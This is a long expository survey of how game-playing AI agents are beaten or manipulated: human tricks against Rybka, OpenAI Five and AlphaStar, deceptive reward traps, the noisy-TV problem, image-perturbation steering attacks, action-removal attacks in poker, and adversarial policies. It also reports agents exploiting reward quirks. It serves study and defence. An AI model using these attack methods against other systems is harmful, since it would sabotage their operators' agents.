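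Nakamura opened passively and let Rybka gain space until pawns blocked the whole board. Then he traded two rooks for two less valuable pieces. On Shannon's scale, each exchange gains the opponent 5 − 3 = 2 points, so Rybka's material score rose by 4. But rooks need open lines and there were none, so the extra material was worth almost nothing. Rybka had no way through, but the score still put it well ahead.

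As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka had to choose between a draw, scored as 0, and a pawn advance that opened the position. If it scored the position after the advance at, say, +3, it would prefer the advance, which was in fact a serious error. Rybka, by then very short of time, also failed to deal with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his remaining pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

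So Nakamura gave up material, while Rybka gave up a safe draw. The popular version fits an earlier game better. In a 2007 match between engines, the operator of the program Zappa declined a draw in a position that Zappa had no chance of winning by normal means. He knew that Rybka rated itself ahead and would give up a pawn once the fifty moves were nearly over. It did, and Zappa won. The operator didn't need better moves than Zappa could already find, because he knew how Rybka valued a draw compared with a small material lead.

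Copeland also recalls that masters drew with Rybka by closing the position before anyone learned to win this way. They improved by trial and error, while the engine repeated its mistakes because it retained nothing between games.

Nakamura's trick no longer worked in 2014, when he played a match against the engine Stockfish with Rybka advising him for part of it. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, a Chess.com report, describes a game in which he seemed to have closed every line of attack and may have been waiting for Stockfish to weaken itself as the fifty-move limit approached. Instead, he opened the position himself with a pawn push on move 115, because Rybka's analysis indicated that Stockfish was preparing to open it. This left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147.

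Stockfish now reduces its score gradually as moves pass without a capture or pawn move, so a locked position drifts towards 0 instead of looking like a win until the last moment. Engines have also replaced most of the handmade formula with a small neural network, trained on the results of deeper searches, that detects slow advantages the old formulas missed. Kramnik's method had already stopped working by 2006, when he lost a second match to Deep Fritz 4 to 2.

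Engines have improved greatly since 2007. In 2022, a tester ran 1,000-game blitz matches in which newer engines started a knight down against a 2007 version of Rybka. Starting a knight down normally loses the game between equal players, but Komodo Dragon still scored 37 percent and Stockfish 29 percent. Engines still misjudge some fortresses and report an advantage where neither side can make progress. This usually just wastes time, or at worst makes them miss a win, and it no longer gives a human a realistic way to beat them.

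### Arimaa, a game designed against search

Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue led Omar Syed, a computer engineer, to design a game that people would learn easily but chess methods would handle badly. He published the rules of Arimaa in 2002 and offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat three top human players, each in a series of three games, on ordinary hardware. The offer ran until 2020.

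Arimaa uses a chessboard and the same number of pieces, ranked from elephant down to rabbit. A stronger piece can push or pull a weaker one, including into one of four trap squares, and a player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side. Three features hinder a program:

- Each player arranges the pieces before the game, in any of 64,864,800 ways, so a program cannot store useful opening moves.
- A turn consists of up to four steps, which gives about 17,000 possible turns against about 35 in chess. A search that reaches eight turns by each side in chess reaches only about three in Arimaa.
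- Captures are rare and come late. The median first capture is on turn 12, compared with turn 6 in chess, and a typical game has eight captures instead of seventeen. A formula that mostly counts pieces therefore has little to work with for much of the game.

These features made the horizon effect much worse. Good players kept the position closed, because once it opened up, programs found tactics that people missed. They avoided risk while they improved the placement of their pieces. The program's material count stayed level until the human's advantage was too large to resist, and top players often won without losing a piece.

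The program Sharp won the Arimaa prize in 2015, beating its three opponents by 7 games to 2. Its programmer, David Wu, later wrote the Go program KataGo. Sharp still searched the way chess programs do, but it had learned from strong players' games which turns to examine first, so it wasted much less effort on the thousands of others. Syed had hoped that Arimaa would force programmers to invent new kinds of artificial intelligence. Humans stayed ahead for thirteen years, but Sharp overtook them mainly with a better version of a familiar method.

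### OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and creep pulling

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played one against one instead of in teams of five. Each player controls a hero, and each side has a stream of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, that march along a path, called a lane, towards the enemy's defensive towers. A player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. The agent learned by self-play, with rewards for winning and for simpler things such as its own health and the number of creeps it finished off.

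In August 2017, OpenAI's bot beat several of the world's best players at Dota 2's annual championship. One of them, Sumail, lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. The organisers then let visitors try to beat it by any means, and the visitors played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) sorts the successful methods into three kinds, of which creep pulling is the strangest.

In creep pulling, the player leaves the lane and goes behind the bot's defences to where its new creeps appear. Creeps automatically chase an enemy hero who provokes them, so the player provokes each new group and leads the growing crowd around the map. About four creeps appear every half minute, so the player can divert around forty in five minutes.

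Meanwhile, the player's own creeps march up the lane, with no enemy creeps in their way, and attack the bot's tower. The tower shoots some of them, but more keep arriving until it falls, and the player wins without fighting the bot. The player's hero serves as bait for the enemy creeps. The bot loses because it doesn't respond as a human would, such as by killing each attacking group before it reaches the tower or by hunting down the player while the enemy creeps chase him.

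OpenAI attributed such failures to situations very unlike any the bot had encountered. Running behind enemy lines is a bad idea against a competent opponent, so copies of the bot soon stop doing it in self-play, and the bot gets no practice at countering it.

The other two methods were more ordinary. Some players bought items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and then had to kill it a second time. Others, who were already among the best few percent of players, hit it with three to five powerful attacks in a short time, before it had gained any strength.

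A professional known as Pajkatt had found a weakness a few days earlier. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than usual and invited the bot to fight. The bot was very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced someone with an early wand. It accepted fights that looked favourable, and Pajkatt healed himself and won. He deceived the bot through its value estimate, which was right about every opponent it had met in training. OpenAI added the early wand to the list of purchases used in training, and the bot learned to deal with it.

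The next version of the bot used bait of its own. It gave up a surprising amount of health at the start of each game. OpenAI's staff first thought this was a fault, then saw that the bot was luring the copies it trained against into attacking recklessly. With more self-play the copies learned to counter this, and the behaviour disappeared. So self-play can discover both a bait and its counter, provided that the bait works against some opponent in training.

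One player tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, the animals that carry items from the shop, but failed.

### Randomised training

Patching tricks one at a time cannot protect an agent against tricks that nobody has found. OpenAI's more general answer was to vary the training games. OpenAI (2018) recalls that in March 2017 its first agent defeated other bots but became confused against people. The developers began to randomize the units' health, speed and starting level, in training games only, and the agent started to beat people. Later, when a test player was beating it consistently, the developers increased the variation and he began to lose.

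The method works by breaking the link between the agent's own style and the situations it sees in training. If every opponent moves at the usual speed, the agent can learn a safe distance that is correct only for that speed. When speeds vary, relying on a fixed distance loses some training games, so the agent has to account for the opponent's actual speed, and nobody has to foresee which item a human might buy to become faster.

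Randomisation helps only with what the developers vary, though. They first used it five months before the championship, yet visitors there still found their three methods. Changing a hero's speed or health would rarely produce a player who runs behind the enemy towers and collects forty creeps.

OpenAI said it could fix the agent's weakness to the three methods in the one-against-one game the same way as its weakness to Pajkatt's trick. For the full game, it argued that "such issues aren't exploits at all" and that the agent would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations". Players in the full game routinely leave their lanes, gang up on one hero and change the flow of creeps. Tactics that look like loopholes in a duel are therefore normal play there, and an agent that cannot answer them is not good enough yet.

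OpenAI Five's developers therefore randomised much more. They varied the heroes and their purchases and, for part of each game, assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for straying. They also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward, so that the agent would sometimes find it weak enough to kill and learn that the fight was worthwhile. The agent played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat styles it had abandoned.

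### MaNa's drops against AlphaStar

The best-known human trick against AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, came a few months before OpenAI Five's public trial. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, 5–0 in private games. In January 2019, he beat a newer version in a live broadcast.

MaNa loaded a few strong ground units into a flying transport and landed them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army was on its way to attack, but all of it turned back to defend. MaNa flew his units away before it arrived. When the army set out again, he returned, and it turned back again. A human would probably have left a few units at home or built aircraft to shoot the transport down. AlphaStar did neither, and while its army went back and forth, MaNa built an army well suited to beating it.

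This is a clear case of distraction, because each response was reasonable. A base under attack needs defending, and the agent's only mistake was treating the fifth landing like the first. But a single game is weak evidence of how common such failures were. Also, unlike the version that later climbed the public rankings, the one MaNa faced had trained for only about a week with a new restriction that made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do.

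AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both lost in public after winning in private. The teams paiN Gaming and Big God beat OpenAI Five at the 2018 championship. OpenAI (2019) pointed to both programs' defeats when OpenAI Five beat the world champions on a live broadcast in April 2019. OpenAI's developers had known that players could exploit their one-against-one bot with clever strategies. They didn't know whether the same was true of OpenAI Five, so they opened it to the public for four days to find out.

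### The Arena

OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its games in this public trial, called the Arena, but that figure includes many games that people did not finish. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games the program won, some of them right after the choice of heroes, before play had begun. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 percent. The agent was still extremely hard to beat, but the smaller number is a better guide to how people fared when they played on.

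GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, more than six hours into the event. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who needed 45 minutes and were accused of cheating. GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. That figure somewhat overstates their strength, since a team that played once and won by luck would count as having won all its games.

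One team, though, won ten games in a row, the best result of the event. Even with a 24 percent chance of winning each game, a team would do this by luck less than once in a million attempts, so this team must have had a method. The agent's policy did not change during the event, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that this let teams repeat whatever had worked.

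According to ONE Esports, the team refused to fight as a group and attacked whichever lanes the agent's heroes had left, a tactic called split-pushing. They also intercepted the agent's creeps on their way to the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes made little progress even when they stood in front of the base. The human players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to damage buildings and leave. They bought items for destroying buildings, and once the agent's main structure, the Ancient, was exposed, they demolished it before the agent returned to defend it.

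The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times avoided the large group battles it favoured and focused on buildings, which decide the result. OpenAI Five relied heavily on these battles and was better at them than any human team. Berner and colleagues report that early in training it prioritised them over gathering resources and fell far behind if the other side avoided them. The final version was more flexible and would gather resources when it was losing. The researchers suspected that the extra rewards, which included some for kills, had influenced its style.

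The creep tactics also show that the problem from 2017 persisted in the full game. Players killed the agent's creeps to keep their own base standing, much as a player in the duel had led the bot's creeps away so that its tower fell. Both methods depend on controlling units that the agent doesn't command and on the agent failing to correct for it. However, the exploit was much harder to carry out in the full game. The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, when 5,500 already placed a player in the top one percent.

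Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, concluded that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that bots with hand-written rules suffer from. That seems fair, as long as the emphasis is on "easy". Players pooled their discoveries in forums and chat groups, yet fewer than one team in a hundred turned them into a win. But one determined opponent won ten times out of ten, so exploits that are hard to execute still matter to anyone who wants a program to withstand such opponents.

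Brockman thought that more training could teach the agent to deal with invisibility, but could not fix weaknesses caused by the fixed rules that OpenAI's programmers had written for some parts of its play, such as the order in which heroes bought items and the control of the courier. The fixed buying order may also have made invisibility harder to deal with, since players normally counter it by buying items that reveal hidden heroes.

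The agent learned nothing from the Arena, and OpenAI's developers said that adding the human games to its training would have had little effect. GamesBeat reported that the agent played 10.7 years of game time with and against people, about as much as it generated every 12 minutes by playing itself, so self-play would have far outweighed the few games that exposed a weakness.

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five after the event, partly because every update to the game would have required retraining. In May and June 2019 it trained a replacement called Rerun from scratch, which beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games. But OpenAI Five had learned by much the same method and had no incentive to split-push, hide or cut off creeps. The public never played Rerun, so nobody knows whether the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row could have beaten Rerun too.

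## Can an agent be lured away from its goal by bait or false signals?

Players found their tricks against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots by trial and error. Researchers have also built traps to test which agents fall for them and how much access the person setting the trap needs. Some traps use bait without falsifying anything the agent observes. Other experiments tamper with the game, for example by altering the images the agent receives or taking away some of its moves. Tampering gives an adversary much finer control than bait, but it requires access that an ordinary opponent doesn't have.

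### Games whose rewards mislead

*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of small arcade games in which the easiest points lead away from the highest score. It tests planners, programs that rely mainly on search instead of training, from the General Video Game AI competition, where programs play games their developers have not seen. The planners have access to the rules and the full state of the game, so with unlimited time they could check every sequence of moves and avoid the traps. But they have only about 40 milliseconds per move, so they must take shortcuts, and each trap exploits one of them.

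A greed trap works on planners that look only a short way ahead. In SisterSaviour, the player finds three hostages and some scorpions that it cannot yet fight. Killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1. A player that rescues all three can then defeat the scorpions for 14 points each, but a player that kills the hostages loses the game. A planner whose search ends before the fight kills the hostages, because that earns 6 points and rescuing them earns only 3.

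A smoothness trap works on planners that sample possible futures and concentrate on the kinds that have scored well so far. In DeceptiZelda, a safe route gives 2 points, one for a key and one for the exit it opens, while a corridor full of spiders leads to an exit worth 10. Suppose 95 of every 100 random attempts at the corridor end in death and score nothing. The corridor then averages 0.5 points, against 2 for the safe route, so the planner soon stops exploring it, even though reaching its exit would score five times as much.

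A generality trap works on programs that form rules about objects. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine pieces of food gives the player 1 point, and the tenth kills the player. A program that has concluded from the first nine that food is good will eat the tenth.

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 planners ten times on each level, for 360 runs per level. For eight of the eleven levels, the table shows how many runs took the better course.

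| Level | Bait | Better course | Runs that took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Coins nearby, on a path that closes behind the player | A path with more coins, farther away | 116 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | A safe exit | The corridor with the 10-point exit | 4 |
| SisterSaviour | Killing the hostages | Rescuing them, then fighting | 14 |
| Butterflies | Catching every butterfly at once | Letting more hatch first | 158 |
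| Flower | Picking flowers early | Waiting until they are worth more | 133 |
| Invest | Keeping the points already earned | Spending them for a larger later return | 124 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | A tenth piece of food | Stopping at nine | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | An exit that wins the game at once | Eating nine pieces, then leaving | 48 |

Different planners fell for different traps. IceLab, which switches between several algorithms and came first overall, took the better course in every run on six levels but never did so in DeceptiZelda or SisterSaviour. In Butterflies it took the better course in only two of ten runs, while Greedy Search, a very simple program ranked 33rd, did so in nine. Three otherwise capable programs failed almost completely at WaferThinMints, and Anderson and colleagues inferred that they were learning rules about objects. In a second experiment, programs that evolve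 whole sequences of actions by mutation and selection did better than most at DeceptiZelda, and tree search did better at SisterSaviour. However, all the programs together solved the first DeceptiZelda level in only 10 of 500 runs, so that comparison rests on very few successes.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that a designer could build a game to defeat any program on their list, and their results support this well. They also suggest that more sophisticated agents are easier to deceive because they rely on more assumptions. The evidence for that is mixed. A program that usually finished in the competition's top five came 15th in their tests, but depth-first search, about the simplest method, came last and never found the better course in the main experiment.

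Whether the planners failed the second WaferThinMints level also depends on the player's intended goal. The level differs from the first only in having an exit, and most planners took the exit early because they preferred winning at once to collecting more points. Anderson and colleagues judged by points and counted this as a failure, but it would be a success if the goal were to win.

To set such a trap, an adversary must control the game's layout and, in the purest form of the trap, the reward for each object. Only the game's designer controls both. But in games where players build levels or drop objects, a rival controls part of the layout and can use the game's existing rewards as bait. So bait is one of the more realistic attacks, provided that the rival knows how the agent searches.

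### The same bait for an agent that learns

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *“Superstition” in the Network*, tested A2C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on four of these games. A2C learns from the screen and the score, without simulating future moves. They trained five agents per game, each for five million frames.

In DeceptiCoins, the agents learned the better path on the two smaller levels but settled for the nearby coins on the largest. In Flower, training eventually made them worse. A flower's value grows from 0 points to 10, and the untrained agents were so slow that many flowers had time to grow. The trained agents found an efficient circuit and picked every flower almost as soon as it sprouted. They averaged 229 points, while a simple planner averaged 605. In WaferThinMints, they averaged −6.2, the lowest of the seven programs compared.

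The agents' strangest behaviour came in Invest, where a player can hand points to three bankers and get more back later. The agents first learned to avoid all three, because investing at first only loses points. Later they returned to the banker who repays soonest, after 30 steps. After investing, each agent ran to a far corner, waited there for the payment, and ran back to invest again. Standing beside the banker would have been faster. The walk took about as long as the repayment, so the agents had apparently learned that investing and then touching the corner produces points. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals. The habit still earned an average of 69.6 points, more than five of the six planners earned. It also made the agents predictable, since anyone who had watched a few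 games could tell which corner they would visit next.

A2C dates from 2016, and Bontrager and colleagues expected that newer methods might solve their games. Researchers still use bait to test new methods. *Reward Inflation* (2026), which studies a way of scaling up rewards during training, uses a slippery 8 × 8 grid with a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1. Reaching either goal ends the game. An agent counts as trapped if, after training, it reaches the nearby goal more often than the distant one in 1,000 test games.

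The nearby goal is at least 5 steps from the start and the distant one at least 14. Ignoring slips and holes, an agent with a discount of 0.99 should value the nearby goal at 0.25 × 0.99⁵ = 0.24 and the distant one at 0.99¹⁴ = 0.87. A trapped agent has therefore failed by its own objective, unlike the agent that kept collecting the reappearing coin. This usually happens because the agent stops exploring before it has reached the distant goal often enough to learn its value, so the test compares two exploration schedules, one twice as long as the other. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a chain of positions for a similar purpose, with a distracting reward 15 steps from the start, on the side away from the goal. It tests whether extra rewards during training help the agent reach the goal despite this distraction.

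*AutoEnv* (2025) includes a bait test for agents that read text, a 10 × 10 grid in which a tile's symbol may not show how the tile behaves. The agent sees only the area around it and has 30 steps to find the one true goal. But the instructions warn it that appearances may be deceptive and advise it to test tiles first, which an adversary would not do. The grid therefore measures how carefully an agent can investigate once it is suspicious.

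### The noisy television

In many games, rewards are so rare that an agent almost never finds one by chance. Developers therefore often add a bonus for exploring:

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the reward from the game, rⁱ is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. A common bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. The bonus for a room fades as the agent learns to predict it, so the agent moves on to new rooms.

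The method fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a television shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. At a discount of 0.99, watching forever is worth 0.25 × 99 × β = 24.75β, while a reward of 1 at a goal twelve steps away is worth 0.89. Once β exceeds about 0.036, watching is worth more than reaching the goal, so a random screen can lure the agent away just as the reappearing coin does. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curious programs.

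*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment with agents that had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found it, and agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough. The usual account, in which the agent stays in front of the screen for ever, therefore overstates what happened in this experiment.

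The researchers had not seen the problem in their ordinary games, so they built the maze. Curiosity still changed how some of those games went. In Pong, an agent trained only on curiosity learned to prolong rallies instead of scoring. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

One early remedy was to predict only the features of a scene that the agent can affect. This fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the image on a screen, because the random image is then a result of its own action. Another remedy, random network distillation, trains the agent to predict a fixed random network's output for the current image instead of predicting the next image. The error shrinks as images become familiar. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that this protects an agent from a screen that switches among a few images but not from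 one that keeps showing new ones. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested such agents in a maze where they could call up pure visual noise at any time, and found that the noise still attracted them most.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Their bonus is the logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the agent's prediction model, minus the logarithm of the current error. For the black-and-white television, both errors are 0.25, so the bonus is zero. If the error for a new room falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the bonus is ln 10, or about 2.3. Rewarding shrinking errors also dates from 1991, so the paper's main novelty is estimating the earlier error with a second network.

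One study compared seven exploration methods, including a new one, on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how much of the range of positions and speeds each one explored. It then added an action that froze the car and showed random numbers. Coverage by the method that predicts only what the agent can affect fell from 91 percent to 13. The new method fell from 77 percent to 67, the smallest loss of the seven, but without the random numbers it explored less than three of the others, which covered about 90 percent. In principle, an adversary could also counter the new method with a screen showing an endless series of patterns that are learnable but useless.

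An adversary can lure a curious agent by placing a source of randomness where the agent can see or trigger it, without knowing the agent's code or task. This works only while the agent is receiving the curiosity bonus, which usually happens only during training. The attack is therefore a realistic way to waste a rival's training time, and the same problem can arise by accident for any developer whose game contains a lot of randomness.

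### An addictive reward

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2027), which appeared in July 2026, measured how the strength of a bait changes behaviour. Prasad tried to imitate psychological disorders in agents by changing one reward or setting at a time. For addiction, Prasad placed a "drug" tile opposite the goal. The goal gives a reward once, while the tile gives a bonus every time, and the bonus never shrinks.

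In a three-dimensional environment seen in first person, agents without the bonus spent no time on the tile. With bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, they spent an average of 63, 78 and 74 percent of their time there over five runs. The bonus changed where they went but not how much they moved. In a simpler grid world, the two smallest of four bonuses had almost no effect, while agents given the two largest spent 50 and 76 percent of their time on the tile. Prasad puts the threshold near a bonus of 0.05. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, twenty steps on the tile at that rate give the same total, so a threshold in that region is unsurprising.

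The result mostly confirms what the arithmetic predicts, and Prasad treats these curves as a check that the method works. In a more informative test, Prasad removed the bonus from addicted agents in the grid world and continued training. Their time on the tile fell to zero, while agents that kept the bonus spent 68 percent of their time there.

Learned avoidance lasted longer than the effect of bait. Another group of agents had learned to avoid a tile that gave a shock on the short route to the goal. After Prasad removed the shock and trained them further, they took the short route only 20 percent of the time, because agents that avoid the tile never learn that it is safe. This rose to 90 percent only after training that penalised the detour and then gradually removed the penalty. An adversary may therefore be able to stop frightening a learning agent after a while and keep most of the effect,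 but has to keep supplying bait to lure one.

An ordinary rival cannot set the rewards an agent trains on, but if the game already contains a repeatable reward, the rival might get the same effect by making that reward easier to reach.

### Steering an agent through its observations

An adversary who can alter what the agent sees doesn't need bait at all. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed an "enchanting attack" that leads an agent to a position of the adversary's choosing. It repeats four steps:

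1. The adversary samples 2,000 possible sequences of actions. A separate model, trained on video of the game, predicts the image each sequence would lead to.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences whose final images come closest to the target, samples new ones like them, and after a few rounds picks the best.
3. It computes a small change to the current image that makes the agent take the first action in that sequence.
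4. The agent moves, and the adversary plans again from the new position.

Because the attack replans, it can recover if the agent doesn't take the planned action. The changes to the image are less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is under two of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey image.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games, against agents trained by DQN and by A3C, the method from which A2C derives. In three games, it reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted the future less accurately. Success was probably easier because the targets were positions that random actions had already reached from the same starting point, and because the final image only had to be close to the target image overall. In a game such as Pong, two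 images can be nearly identical while the ball is in different places.

The same paper describes an attack that alters fewer images by using the agent's own preferences to choose when to act. The adversary subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred action. In Pong, this gap might be 0.05 when the ball is far away and the agent has almost no preference between moves, but 0.9 when the ball is close and a wrong move loses the point. Altering only the images where the gap was large, about a quarter of them, did as much harm as altering every image.

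Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave Pong agents a new objective, which was to make the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side. They left each agent's network unchanged and put a second network in front of it that adds a small disturbance to each image. They trained this second network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit that region. Under its influence, eight agents that had learned to win at Pong hit the region about as often as agents trained from the start to do so. At the strength the researchers mostly used, the disturbances were visible but wouldn't have bothered a human player.

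These attacks need a lot of access. Tretschk and colleagues assume that the adversary has enough computing power, can inspect the agent's network while preparing the attack, can train in the same environment, and can change the agent's input during play. They also assume that the agent stays the same throughout. Lin and colleagues' attack also needs an accurate predictive model of the game. An ordinary opponent in an online game has none of this, but an operator who runs the game server, or an intruder in the software between the game and the agent, might have most of it.

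### Finding the best attack

Most tampering methods are heuristics, so a better attack may exist. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best attack on a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem. At each step of the game, the adversary can change the true state of the game, then what the victim observes, then the action the victim has chosen, and finally the reward the victim receives. The adversary is limited to a set of permitted changes, which keeps the attack physically possible or hard to notice.

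The fixed victim becomes part of the adversary's environment, as in Gleave and colleagues' robot games. The adversary's state is whatever has happened so far in the current step, and its actions are the permitted changes. Its reward can be the victim's loss, or 1 each time the victim does what the adversary wanted. Each step has four turns, so the adversary's discount factor is the fourth root of the original, which keeps the relative value of rewards the same.

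Any standard learning method can therefore find the attack, even if the adversary doesn't initially know the victim's policy or the game's rules. In games small enough to write out, the effort grows only polynomially with the size of the game. That guarantee doesn't extend to a deep network playing from images, where learning may stall before it finds the best attack.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the result on a 10 × 10 grid, where the victim must cross from one corner to the other within 20 steps. It earns 1 for each step it ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 steps, so perfect play earns 3. The adversary could interfere only in two unguarded areas at the edges. By changing what the victim saw, the adversary tricked it into lava and reduced its score to −100. Changing the victim's actions reduced the score to −160. Moving the victim directly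 reduced it only to 0, because the victim walked out of the lava as soon as it arrived. A victim that knew which areas were unguarded took an equally short route between them and still earned 3.

Defence is harder in general. If the adversary can alter observations, finding even a near-optimal defence is NP-hard, and no known method always finds one in polynomial time. If the adversary cannot alter observations and the victim sees the whole state of the game, the best defence can often be computed in polynomial time. An owner who can protect only one thing should therefore probably protect the agent's observations.

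### Taking moves away

An adversary can also remove some of an agent's legal actions without changing its observations or rewards. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied this in small poker games. The simplest, Kuhn poker, has three cards and a single bet. The adversary learned to stop a player with the best card from calling a bet, which forced a fold, and to stop a player with the worst card from folding, which forced a call.

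The larger games were versions of Leduc poker, which has two rounds of betting. The biggest used 40 cards and had 5,531 distinct situations for the victim, a DQN agent. The victim lost 0.09 a hand without interference, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 against the trained adversary. Kujur divides the last two losses and reports that the adversary did 4.8 times as much damage as random removal. The ratio is 5.4 if the 0.09 lost without interference is first subtracted from both.

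Both figures mix two effects, because the trained adversary may differ from the random one in how many situations it affects as well as which ones. In ordinary Leduc poker, Kujur controlled for this by having the random adversary interfere in exactly as many situations. The trained adversary then caused 2.2 times the loss, which is the better estimate of what careful targeting adds. The choice of action also mattered in a simple chase game on a grid. Always removing the move "up" had no effect because the agent went around, but an adversary that chose which action to remove in each position lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

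More training didn't help agents whose actions had been removed. In ordinary Leduc poker, an agent lost 0.58 a hand when actions were removed only after training, and 2.65 when it went on training without them. Its opponent was learning too, and a player with fewer options is easier to beat. Training with randomly missing actions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but another version of this method made no real difference. Kujur suggests protecting the few decisions where losing an option does the most harm.

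In the main experiments, the adversary saw the victim's private cards and changed the legal moves before the victim chose. The attack was weaker when the adversary couldn't see those cards, but the victim still lost 1.71 a hand, compared with 0.98 when actions disappeared at random. A platform operator has this kind of control, and something similar can happen by accident when a robot's motor fails or a company withdraws a service that an agent depends on. An opponent at the table can remove options only by making legal moves.

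## How can a weak opponent be trained to beat a superhuman player?

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies that beat simulated robots. A later adversarial policy was trained against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, and won more than 97 percent of its games against the program. This policy plays Go so badly in general that a beginner can beat it.

### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

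Once a victim stops learning, it is in effect part of the adversary's environment, as the runner was in the blocking game, so the adversary faces a one-player problem. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it to keep retraining from introducing new faults.

Let T(s′ | s, a, v) be the probability that position s leads to position s′ when the adversary plays a and the victim plays v. If the victim's policy π chooses v with probability π(v | s), the adversary faces a game with the rule

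T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v)

where the sum runs over the victim's possible moves. The adversary's reward changes in the same way. The adversary doesn't need to know π, because it can play many games and see what happens.

A penalty kick with invented numbers shows why a winning strategy can look absurd. A clean shot scores 60 percent of the time against a goalkeeper who stands and 95 percent against one who lies down, while a stumbling shot scores 5 percent of the time against either. A good kicker shoots cleanly nine times in ten whatever the goalkeeper does. Against that kicker, lying down concedes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 goals a kick, and standing concedes 0.545. Suppose one kicker has never seen a goalkeeper lie down and shoots cleanly only one time in five when that happens. Lying down then concedes 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23 goals a kick, so it is the better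 choice against this kicker, though it is still a terrible choice against other good kickers.

Gleave and colleagues found a similar result in a penalty game between two humanoid robots, where their adversarial goalkeeper never stood up. They rewarded each adversary for winning, penalized it for losing or drawing, and trained it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

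The adversaries did less well in sumo wrestling, where they could not lie down because a player who falls over loses. One learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary trained opponents did. The attack mostly failed when four-legged robots played sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary needs a complicated enough body to confuse its victim, since the victim receives 24 numbers for a humanoid's joint positions and 15 for a four-legged robot's. But the comparison covers only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

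To test whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims, the researchers tried a robot that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. These won 30 to 50 percent of the time in the penalty game, but less than 1 percent of the time in sumo and in the blocking game. So the victims could usually cope with strange opponents, but the adversaries had found particular postures that the victims couldn't handle.

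### Aiming at the victim's attention

In 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method by telling the adversary what kind of weakness to look for. Gleave and colleagues had rewarded only the result. Wu, Guo and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

λ × (change in the victim's next action − change in what the victim observes)

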